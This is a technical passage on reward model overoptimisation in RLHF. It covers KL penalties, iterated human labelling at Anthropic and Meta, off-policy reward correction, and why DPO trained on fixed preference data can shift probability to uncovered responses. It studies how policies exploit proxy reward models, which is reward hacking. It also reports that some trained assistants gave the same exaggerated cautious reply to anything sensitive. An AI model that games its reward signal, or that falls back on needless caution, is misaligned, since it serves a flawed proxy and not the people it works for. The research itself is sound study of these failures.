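They also tested the KL penalty, which most of their PPO runs did not use. Adding it did not measurably improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop moving earlier, much as ending the run would have done. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds, the KL penalty protects against overoptimisation only by limiting how far the policy moves, so developers would still need another way to find out where to stop.

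This 2022 test was synthetic, using GPT-3 models and a judge whose scores counted as correct by definition. It therefore leaves out the problems that arise when people choose a response that only looks good. The pattern has still held up in later work, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods with no separate reward model.

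A newer study looks at the size of the dataset. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true reward one can gain from M comparisons if the policy may move no further than a KL divergence of K. In their mathematical model, the best possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit. Beyond a certain point, letting the policy move further brings no benefit without more comparisons, and the number needed grows very quickly. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41%.

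They checked this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the general finding of sharply diminishing returns.

Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses sampled from the reference policy, without training any policies. Their theory also assumes that the choice of pairs to label uses no information about which responses are good. New samples from a partly trained policy break that assumption, since the policy already reflects earlier labels. The slow growth is therefore a limit on datasets collected in advance, and may not apply to labels gathered as the policy improves.

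### Refitting the reward model to old labels

The usual remedy for an out-of-date reward model is to label new responses. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to do without new labels. They observe that a reward model cannot represent human preferences perfectly, so training can only find the closest fit on the responses it has. The closest fit for the supervised model's responses is usually not the closest fit for a later policy's responses. Even unlimited labels on the supervised model's responses would not close this gap, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the fit for those responses.

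In a toy problem, the response is a position on a plane, and the reward model is a network too small to copy the true reward everywhere. The reward model is trained on positions near the starting policy and ranks pairs there well. As PPO moves the policy away, the ranking gets worse, and the true reward first rises and then falls.

Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, refits the reward model to the old comparisons with new weights. Each pair gets the weight

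(π(A) × π(B)) / (π_old(A) × π_old(B))

where A and B are the two responses, π is the current policy and π_old is the supervised model that wrote them. A pair that the current policy would be more likely to write counts for more. Statisticians call this importance weighting, and with enough data it gives the reward model that new labels on the current policy's responses would have given. In the toy problem, two such refits took the policy close to the best possible reward.

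For language models, Ackermann and colleagues refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. At each refit they also made the current policy the new reference policy, on the grounds that the reward model was now accurate there. They tested the method on Reddit summaries and on short chatbot answers, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model supplying the labels and judging the results. The table shows how often it preferred each policy's summaries to the human-written ones:

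| Policy | Frozen reward model | Reward model refitted twice |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points, and each other row reports a single run. The largest model used GRPO, a method related to PPO that needs no value model. On chatbot answers, the gains were only about three or four points. When the language model GPT-4.1 nano gave the labels and judged the summaries, the method also raised the win rate, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

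It is less clear that the corrected reward model caused the improvement. In a separate set of single runs, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. PPO with the original frozen reward model, but with the reference policy updated as in the full method, won 67.5%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without correcting the reward model. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method.

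The weights are another reason for doubt. Exact importance weights vary so much that a few pairs would dominate the training, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. With that exponent, a pair that has become a million times less likely under the current policy counts for only about 1.4% less than before. Probabilities of whole responses can change by much more than a factor of a million, so the weights are not quite equal, but they are far from those in the theory. Larger exponents, which flatten the weights less, gave similar results, with no clear trend. The experiments support the idea that a frozen reward model and a fixed reference policy limit PPO, but they are weak evidence that reweighting old comparisons makes the reward model much more accurate.

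Reweighting also cannot supply evidence that the old comparisons lack. If the labellers never saw a cheerful but uninformative explanation of the tides, the dataset has no pair whose weight could be raised to correct the reward model.

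## Repeating the pipeline with new human labels

The direct way to get the missing comparisons is to have people compare the current policy's responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this with chat assistants of up to 52 billion parameters. For about five weeks, Anthropic gave its labellers new policies roughly once a week.

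### Anthropic's weekly loop

The labellers held open-ended conversations with the models. At each turn they saw two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that response. In a separate task called red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

Each round began with the best policy the researchers could train with PPO. Labellers talked to it, producing new comparisons. The researchers added these to all the earlier ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, and trained new policies against those reward models. They started new models each round instead of continuing to train the old ones, and acknowledged that this is not the conventional meaning of "online". Within a PPO run, the reward model stayed frozen, as it had for InstructGPT.

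The motive for repeating the pipeline was that the reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored well. Good responses are harder to tell apart and tend to have similar scores, and the dataset contained few of them. New labels can fix the shortage, but they don't make good responses easier to tell apart.

A second warning came from splitting the comparisons in half and training a reward model on each half. The researchers optimised a policy against the first reward model and used the second only as a check. Their scores agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model gave higher scores than the second. This check needs no new labels, but it can miss mistakes that both reward models share.

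Bai and colleagues reasoned that a policy trained to score well would supply the high-scoring responses the dataset lacked. They relied very little on the KL penalty. With their β of 0.001, a divergence of 100 reduced the reward by only 0.1, and they suspected they could have dropped the penalty.

The project produced three sets of comparisons. The last column shows how often the final reward model, trained on all three, predicted the labellers' choices on held-out pairs.

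| Data | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The initial model, usually the best of 16 samples according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | A succession of policies trained with PPO | 22,000 | None | 67% |

The researchers took the falling accuracy as a sign that the responses were improving and had become harder to tell apart. The smaller amount of online data may also have contributed to the drop.

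They worried that the data would become less varied with each round, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike. To keep some variety, they deployed several policies at once, taken from different rounds and from different points within a training run. This also let them compare the policies using the labellers' choices.

### Testing the value of newer data

Labellers clearly preferred the final online models to models trained without the online data. But the online models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies. One was trained on the base data (about 44,000 comparisons) and the other on an equally large mixture, with about 15,000 comparisons each from the base, rejection-sampling and online sets. Both were trained only for helpfulness and with the same settings,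 and labellers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

This is good evidence that newer comparisons are more useful than the same number of old ones, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weekly loop. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs a reward model but no PPO policy. The labellers also changed during the project, and the researchers think their quality probably improved, so the newer comparisons may have had better labels as well as better responses.

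The loop did not make the reward models fully reliable either. As PPO training continued, labellers' preferences for the online policies still did not match the reward models' predictions.

It also collected no new red-teaming data, although harmlessness had caused trouble earlier in the project. Many policies had learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More labels of the same kind would probably not have helped much. Red-teamers picked the worse response at each turn, so the conversations never reached a sophisticated answer to a harmful request, such as explaining the problem and trying to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues concluded that they should ask labellers for the best response instead.

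### Llama 2 and a tower-building agent

Meta used weekly batches of human labels on a much larger scale for Llama 2-Chat. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 1.4 million comparisons. Meta collected new comparisons using the latest models before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" when the policy starts to produce responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The two responses in each comparison usually came from different versions of the model, to increase variety.

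Llama 2-Chat went through five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Until V4, RLHF training used only rejection sampling, which here also meant training the model to imitate the responses that the reward model scored highest. After that, it added PPO, starting from the model that rejection sampling had produced.

Rejection sampling generates all of a round's responses before training on them, so they become more off-policy as training proceeds, whereas PPO generates new responses after each step. Touvron and colleagues say that repeating the rounds makes this difference less pronounced. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated samples for rejection sampling. The smaller models were trained on those samples, so their data was off-policy from the start.

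Because V3 learned only from V2's responses, it became worse at writing rhyming poems, even though it improved overall. From then on, the team also included the best responses from earlier rounds. They say this fixed the problem and considerably improved performance, but they give no figures.

The Llama 2 team checked for overoptimisation by scoring the policies with a second reward model, trained on a range of public preference datasets. The two reward models' scores did not diverge, and the team suggest that the repeated updates may be the reason. They did not test this explanation by training a comparison policy without those updates. They also did not compare several rounds with one large round on the same number of labels. Llama 2 therefore shows that repeating the pipeline works at scale, but not how much the repetition helps. Meta kept training in rounds for Llama 3, but replaced PPO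 with DPO.

The loop also works outside language models. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a DeepMind agent to build towers in a simulated house. People marked moments of progress or error in 55,000 episodes, then in another 66,000 with the improved agent. The researchers retrained the reward model on both sets and restarted training from the version of the agent that had learned by imitating people. The second agent beat the first and scored above human players, but its reward model had learned from more than twice as much data.

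### What retraining fixes

Gao and colleagues had worked out in 2022 what their formula for overoptimisation implies for repeated rounds. Suppose a policy moves a total distance d from its starting point, where d is again the square root of the KL divergence, in k equal rounds with a new reward model for each. If every round follows the same curve and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k) × (a − b × log(d/k)), and the total improvement is

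R = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

The gain over a single round is b × d × log k. With the invented values used earlier, a = 1 and b = 0.4, the improvement from a single round peaks at 1.8 and falls back to zero at a KL divergence of 148. Four rounds to the same divergence would bring an improvement of about 6.8. Retraining leaves a unchanged, so it would not recover the reward lost to random errors in the reward model. The formula must fail at some point, since otherwise more and shorter rounds would bring unlimited gains.

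Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of the pipeline with labels from a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model instead of people. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled them, and a newly trained proxy reward model guided 6,000 steps of PPO with almost no KL penalty. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy models had 70 million. The researchers ran nearly every version of the experiment eight times.

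In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive past that point if each round restarted from the supervised model. This held even when the proxy learned only from the latest 1,000 comparisons, as many as in the first round, so the improvement came at least partly from labelling newer responses, not just from having more labels. This result is cleaner than Anthropic's because the judge never changed.

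Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Most of that advantage probably came from having more data, since a sample of the pooled comparisons the size of one round did only slightly better than the latest round alone. Averaging the scores or parameters of old reward models brought no clear gain over using the newest one, although averaging scores came close to pooling the data when the proxy reward models had 160 million parameters.

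Restarting from the supervised model was the safest choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, damage from one round carried over to the next. The policies' responses became less varied, and the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. A compromise that blended the parameters of a round's starting and final policies improved steadily but could not recover the runs that had overoptimised most.

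This complicates the 2022 prediction, which assumes that each round continues where the last one ended. But it doesn't refute the prediction, because the formula's gains come from stopping each round early, and Wolf and colleagues let the first round run far past its peak. They stress early stopping when later rounds don't restart from the supervised model.

Improvement slowed after about three rounds. After four, every method still showed some overoptimisation, with the proxy's scores drifting away from the gold model's when the policy moved far enough. Retraining seems to let the policy move further before the reward model fails, but not to prevent the failure.

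The experiment may exaggerate the benefit. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so a proxy trained on 1,000 had a lot of room to improve. The experiment also leaves out labellers' mistakes, as the 2022 experiments did, and each new round would repeat those mistakes.

### Choosing what people compare

Repeating the pipeline is effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming", in the words of the survey *RLHF Deciphered* by Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024). People have to label every batch, and retraining the reward model from scratch on pooled data means processing all the old labels again. With eight equal batches, training processes 36 batches' worth of comparisons in total, compared with eight if the model is trained only once at the end.

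In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce both costs. Their system updates the same reward model and policy after every 64 labels, so it is closer to the 2017 system than to Anthropic's rounds. Earlier attempts at such continuous training tended to collapse after a while. To prevent this, the team added a small positive constant to the signal that tells the policy how strongly to reinforce a response.

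They also choose which responses to compare. For each prompt, the policy writes sixteen responses, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which response in every possible pair would win. The system requests a label for the pair on which the predictions vary most. In one example, the prompt asks whether a remark about water-rich foods is positive or negative. The predictions varied most for "positive" and "Neutral." and least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", a pair whose label would add almost no information.

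With a 9-billion-parameter model, fewer than 20,000 labels matched the result of offline RLHF with 200,000 labels, all of them on the initial model's responses. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones, but that extends the offline curve 5,000 times beyond their data, so I would put little weight on it.

The measured tenfold saving reflects both continuous updating and the choice of pairs. Continuous updating with random pairs also did much better than offline RLHF, as did retraining from scratch after every 25,600 labels. Instead of collecting labels from people, the experiment simulated them with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback, using the same Bradley-Terry formula that the learning system assumes. Real labellers may be less consistent, and a similar rule for choosing pairs had mixed results in the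 2017 system.

Another approach changes what the policy writes. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) uses past comparisons to work out where uncertainty is high and gives the policy a bonus for exploring there. The method outperformed strong baselines and learned more from each label.

But choosing which pairs to label does not always help. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared selection with random choice in online DPO, using models of up to 7 billion parameters and automated judges. With the same number of labels, selection did not consistently improve win rates, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long. They suggest that a modern model's own responses are already informative enough for a random sample to work well.

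The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the selection rules differ. Oh and colleagues chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain what to write, then the pairs whose responses it rated furthest apart. In those pairs, the policy often already predicts with confidence which response is better. Asghari and colleagues instead looked for pairs where the predictions disagreed. The extra computing time also matters less when a person has to supply each label.

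Selecting pairs did help where training was prone to collapse. On a harmlessness task with one of the judges, training on random pairs lowered the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's average score on general benchmarks by 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 because only some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the average score barely changed and no run collapsed.

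## DPO and the fixed preference dataset

Each round of the repeated pipeline requires a batch of human labels, a new reward model and another PPO run. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither the reward model nor PPO. It has the same KL-penalized objective, but trains the policy directly on stored preference pairs, with a loss similar to the one used to train a reward model.

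### From the objective to the loss

The derivation starts from a formula for the best policy under any reward function:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x), the partition function, is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over every possible response to the prompt. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, rewrite the objective for a single prompt in terms of π*:

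E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

The formula is older than DPO, but it is hard to use directly because nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10²²⁵ possible responses of 48 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

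r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the two β log Z(x) terms cancel:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(β log(π*(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π*(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)))

This expresses people's choices entirely in terms of probabilities that language models assign to responses, which are easy to compute. The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π, and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

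−log sigmoid(β log(π(winner | x) / π_ref(winner | x)) − β log(π(loser | x) / π_ref(loser | x)))

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by β log(π / π_ref), which is therefore called the implicit reward. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and the predicted probability that the preferred response wins is 50%. With β = 0.1, raising that probability to 73% requires the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's to grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference, as in the original objective.

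Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The more the implicit reward favors the wrong response, the more weight the update gets. The weight is 0.12 if the preferred response's implicit reward is two points higher than the other's, and 0.88 if it is two points lower. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the language model could degenerate.

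### Where the pairs came from

The derivation works for any two responses to a prompt, regardless of their source. In the paper's outline of the method, developers sample both responses from the reference policy and have people label them. But Rafailov and colleagues expected developers would rather reuse public datasets than collect new ones. If the supervised model that generated a dataset's responses is available, it becomes the reference policy. If not, they suggest fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses and using that, to reduce the mismatch between the reference policy and the data.

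Only one of Rafailov et al.'s three experiments followed the outline. For film reviews, they sampled continuations from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive one. For Reddit summaries, they reused the comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. They say the summaries came from a different but similarly trained supervised model, although the dataset was more mixed than that. For dialogue, they used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic, with responses from a large model they could not identify. They fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the preferred responses to get a reference policy. So DPO's first results on human preferences came from off-policy data.

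DPO's results compared well with PPO's. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, with both methods at the sampling temperature that worked best for PPO. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they preferred DPO's 58% of the time. On film reviews, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's true scores. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a public PPO model to beat the untuned Pythia, so they compared DPO with the best of 128 samples, and DPO did about as well. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and PPO won several later comparisons in which it was better tuned.

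### What the comparisons leave open

DPO is simpler than PPO, but it does not sample from the policy during training. In PPO, the reward model scores responses that the current policy generates, whereas DPO only computes the probabilities of stored responses. The policy may come to generate quite different responses, and DPO training would not detect this.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and β is 1. Multiplying each probability by e^r, where r is the response's reward, gives 0.60, 1.06 and 0.20. Dividing by the total, 1.86, gives the optimal policy's probabilities of 0.32, 0.57 and 0.11. C, the best response, becomes about eleven times as likely as before, but the KL penalty keeps it less likely than B.

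Now suppose the dataset contains only comparisons between A and B. People prefer B 73% of the time, and with enough labels DPO learns this exactly. That fixes the ratio π(B)/π(A) at 1.77, which is correct, but leaves the probability of C free. All three policies below fit the data perfectly. The last two columns show their value under the true objective, first with C's actual reward of 3 and then if C were a bad response with a reward of −3:

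| π(A) | π(B) | π(C) | Objective if C's reward is 3 | Objective if C's reward is −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.62 | −0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.90 | −1.07 | −6.47 |

The untrained reference policy scores 0.42 in the first case and 0.36 in the second. The third policy scores lower, even when C is the best response, because it moves so far from the reference policy.

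Probability can shift towards responses like C because the loss depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser. The loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the loser's probability drops faster. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) cites several teams that saw this happen with DPO. The lost probability has to go to responses outside the dataset, whether good or bad.

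C rarely appears even when the reference policy generates the pairs. Only about 2% of random pairs would compare C with another response, and a dataset of 100 pairs has a 14% chance of containing no such comparison. If the optimal policy generated the pairs, 19% would compare C with another response.

### Early attempts to move the data

In 2023, a group at Google tried twice to train on responses closer to those the finished policy would write. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) uses a loss that falls to zero once the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin. A second term rewards the model for reproducing good reference answers, which keeps it close to its supervised training.

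SLiC-HF tested two ways of training on OpenAI's Reddit comparisons. The "direct" version trained on the stored pairs. In the "sample-rank" version, the supervised model wrote eight new summaries of each post, and a model trained on the human comparisons ranked them. With the direct version, summaries kept getting longer and their length never settled, which the researchers suspected was due to other models' summaries in the data. Sample-rank converged reliably. The ranking model rated sample-rank's summaries above the human-written ones 86% of the time, against 83% for the best checkpoint of the direct version. That model had also labelled the sample-rank training pairs, so it was not an independent measure of quality.

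Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) went further in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, arguing that estimating π* properly requires pairs sampled from π* itself. This is a little too strong, since DPO's formula holds for any pair, and pairs from other sources would also give the right answer with unlimited data and full coverage. With limited data, however, it makes sense to collect comparisons between responses that π* is likely to produce.

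Nobody can sample from π* without knowing the true reward, so their method, RSO, samples from an estimate. The supervised model writes 64 responses to a prompt, a ranking model supplies a reward for each, and the method accepts a response with probability

e^((r − r_max)/β)

where r_max is the highest reward among the remaining candidates. With their setting of β = 0.5, a response one point below the best has a 14% chance. The procedure continues until it has eight responses, which the ranking model then compares in pairs. As β approaches zero this becomes best-of-n sampling, and a very large β accepts everything.

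In the three-response example with β = 1, a draw of A would be accepted 5% of the time, B 14% of the time, and C always. The accepted draws would then follow the optimal probabilities of 0.32 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.11 for C. But C can be accepted only if the supervised model generates it, and there is a 53% chance that none of 64 samples is C.

Liu and colleagues compared three sources of pairs for a 770-million-parameter policy trained with DPO's loss. An AI judge, the language model PaLM 2-L, compared the results with reference answers, and human raters picked the best of the three policies' responses:

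| Source of the pairs | Summaries: AI judge's win rate | Summaries: raters' first choice | Dialogue: AI judge's win rate | Dialogue: raters' first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored human comparisons | 68% | 21% | 24% | 15% |
| Samples from the supervised model | 69% | 10% | 40% | 22% |
| Samples selected by RSO | 72% | 48% | 41% | 31% |

RSO came first in every column, but its training pairs differ from the stored pairs in both their responses and their labels. Humans labeled the stored pairs, while an 11-billion-parameter ranking model labeled the other two sets, so some of the improvement may come from training on labels from a much larger model. That can't explain all of it, because RSO also led when the policy itself had 11 billion parameters, by 70% to 53% over stored comparisons in dialogue, though by only one point on summaries. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison because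 both use the ranking model's labels. Between those rows, human raters found a large benefit from selecting the samples, while the AI judge found a small one.

Both methods remain offline with respect to the policy being trained, because they generate the responses before training starts and don't sample from the policy during training.

### How much coverage each method needs

Xiong and colleagues state the problem informally: to be sure of reaching π*, DPO needs infinitely many comparisons covering the whole space of prompts and responses. Their appendix makes this precise. Suppose that a policy π_off wrote the responses and that there are unlimited labels. DPO then fixes the relative probabilities of the responses that π_off can write, and any choice for the rest fits equally well. To guarantee convergence to π*, the ratio

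π*(y | x) / π_off(y | x)

must therefore be finite for every response to every prompt. The A–B dataset fails this test, because its source never writes C and the optimal policy does. Data sampled from the reference policy passes, with a largest ratio of about 11.

Passing the test guarantees success only with unlimited data. If the ratio is finite but large, comparisons involving some of the optimal policy's responses are very rare. For language models the ratio can be enormous, like the factor of 66 million for OpenAI's summariser.

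Song and colleagues ask what happens when DPO fits the data well but not perfectly. They assume that the reference policy wrote the responses and that the implicit reward has an average squared error of ε on them. Their condition, global coverage, requires a number G such that no policy whatsoever gives any response more than G times its probability under the reference policy. Since one possible policy always writes the rarest response, G is one divided by that response's probability, or 100 in the example. DPO's shortfall from the best achievable objective is then at most proportional to

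G × √ε

They prove that without global coverage there is no guarantee. Their counterexample also has three responses, but the reference policy gives the third zero probability. Suppose the implicit reward is 0.05 too low on both of the others. With β = 1, their probabilities add up to e^(−0.05), or 95%, so the remaining 5% must go to the third response. With β = 0.1, the third response gets 39%. In both cases the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite and the objective is minus infinity, although the policy fits the data almost perfectly.

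Real language models give every response a nonzero probability, so G is finite. But if the reference policy gives each token of a 100-token response a 10% chance, the whole response has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. G is then at least 10¹⁰⁰, which makes the guarantee useless in practice.

For RLHF with a frozen reward model, Song and colleagues prove a similar guarantee with a weaker condition. They assume that the reward model's scores never leave the range from −R to R. The policy that maximises those scores minus the KL penalty then has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference policy. The reference policy needs to cover only policies within that distance, which is called local coverage. If L is the largest ratio that any of these policies reaches, the shortfall is at most proportional to

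L × √ε

where ε is now the reward model's average squared error on the reference policy's responses. L is never larger than G, so this guarantee is at least as good as DPO's.

In this example, the KL penalty limits how much probability the policy can give C. A reward model trained only on A–B pairs has to extrapolate to score C. Suppose it scores A and B correctly, at 0 and 1, and can give C any score from −3 to 3. The optimal KL-penalized policy then gives C a probability between 0.03% and 11%, whereas DPO's loss allows anything from zero to almost 100%. The KL penalty is an average over the policy's own responses, so enforcing it requires sampling from the policy. The stored pairs can't replace those samples because they never contain C.

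Sampling in this way does not show whether C is a good response. If the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 3, RLHF raises C's probability just as it would if the score were correct.

The separation between the methods also depends on assumptions. RLHF would fail as badly as DPO if the reward model could give C an unlimited score, though Song and colleagues point out that developers normally clip or rescale rewards. A limit on the KL divergence also does not guarantee that L is small. With R = 3 and β = 0.1, the limit is 60, and a policy within it could still write the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ response about a quarter of the time. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that L is reasonably small. They prove that local coverage is enough for RLHF, but not that RLHF needs it.

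### Sampling without labels

To test the role of the KL penalty, Song and colleagues built a hybrid called HyPO. It trains on the same stored pairs as DPO, but at every update it also samples new responses from the current policy. Nobody labels these responses, so they add no information about preferences. HyPO uses them only to estimate and penalise the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

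On Reddit summaries, with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%, but the standard deviation over three runs was about 2.5 points for each method, so that gain is less certain. HyPO still did worse than published PPO results on the same task. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory misses part of the benefit of online RLHF and suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

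The theorems also describe the worst case, showing that a terrible policy can fit the data but not that training will find it. Neural networks generalise from one response to another, which can help DPO. In one simulation, Song and colleagues represented each of 100 responses with 16 features and made the reward depend on those features. They collected 10,000 comparisons among the first 50 responses, which did not include the best of the 100. Both DPO and an on-policy method still made that best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average.

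When 500 responses were instead treated as unrelated, so that learning about one revealed nothing about another, DPO still moved probability to responses outside the data, but it had no basis for choosing the good ones. A language model is somewhere between these two cases.

Training can also guard against gaps in the data by penalising uncertainty. Xiong and colleagues analyse offline methods that subtract an estimate of uncertainty from the reward, which lowers the scores of poorly covered responses. If the reward depends linearly on known features, such a method performs nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies poorly. In the three-response example, the penalty would keep the probability of C, the best response, near zero, giving an objective of 0.51 instead of the possible 0.62.

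### The same optimum, but not the same result

Early papers often presented DPO and RLHF as equivalent because the two methods share an optimal policy. Song and colleagues point out that equivalence requires the implicit reward to be right for every possible response. Supervised learning can at best make that reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data. The remaining errors can affect the two methods very differently, despite their shared optimum.

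*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) identifies two more reasons the methods can differ. The first is that one of the models may be unable to represent the right answer, which matters even with unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent π*, RLHF still finds the best available policy, whereas DPO may settle on a worse one. Collecting new pairs during training does not always close this gap. If the reward model is the weaker of the two, DPO has the advantage because it doesn't use a separate reward model. Reward models can be much smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT's was.

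The second reason is how efficiently each method uses its labels. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which a response has d features but only k of them affect the reward. Both methods can represent the right answer. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model that looks for a simple explanation can get it down to roughly

k × log d / n

With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the second figure is about a hundred times smaller, ignoring constants. DPO can't exploit the reward's simplicity because the policy's parameters mix the few relevant features with the rest. The task is artificial, and a more practical way of searching for simple explanations has a weaker guarantee, with an error that shrinks only with the square root of n. Still, the example shows that a separate reward model can learn more than DPO from the same fixed dataset,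 even without sampling new responses.

New labels on new responses bring a further gain. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compare offline learning with a version of DPO that samples a batch from the current policy, gets it labelled, trains and repeats. They measure coverage by how well the sampled responses vary along the features that matter to the optimal policy, which is less demanding than covering every response. Suppose this gives a coverage constant S, where a larger S means worse coverage. To get within a distance e of the optimal policy's parameters, any method limited to labelled pairs from the starting policy needs, in the worst case, on the order of

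S / e²

comparisons. On-policy DPO needs only about

S × log(1/e)

For e = 0.01, that is 10,000 × S compared with 4.6 × S, again ignoring constants. The reduction comes from improving coverage. Once a batch is large enough to move the policy closer to the optimum, the new policy generates more of the responses that matter, so the next batch is more informative. In the three-response example, the share of pairs that compare C with another response would grow from 2% towards 19%.

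On-policy sampling still needs initial coverage. S appears in both formulas, and the first batch must be large enough for the starting policy to produce some useful comparisons. The proof also assumes that the labels follow people's true preferences in every round, which a frozen reward model cannot guarantee.

Kim and colleagues also show that, in theory, choosing responses carefully can replace repeated sampling. Before training, they design a set of comparisons with enough data in every feature direction, and they mix it with samples from the policy. In their model, two rounds are enough no matter how poorly the starting policy covers the optimum.

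## Iterated DPO: training in rounds on the model's own responses

Nobody knows which features of a response matter for a real language model, so we can't reliably design good comparisons in advance. Iterated DPO is a simpler way to improve coverage: it trains on a fixed set of pairs, samples new pairs from the resulting policy, and trains again.

### One round

A round usually has four steps:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt, typically between 4 and 30.
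2. A judge scores the responses.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair. A prompt whose responses all get the same score gives no pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs, sometimes together with pairs from earlier rounds.

The new policy then generates the responses for the next round. Three rounds are common, each with several thousand to about 20,000 prompts. *LegalDrill* (2026) describes this loop as a recent way to improve reasoning, in which either an environment or a stronger model helps produce the pairs.

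Generating responses, judging them and training are separate jobs, so the judge does not have to share memory with the policy during training. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) reports that three rounds over about 64,000 prompts took 35 to 45 hours on four GPUs.
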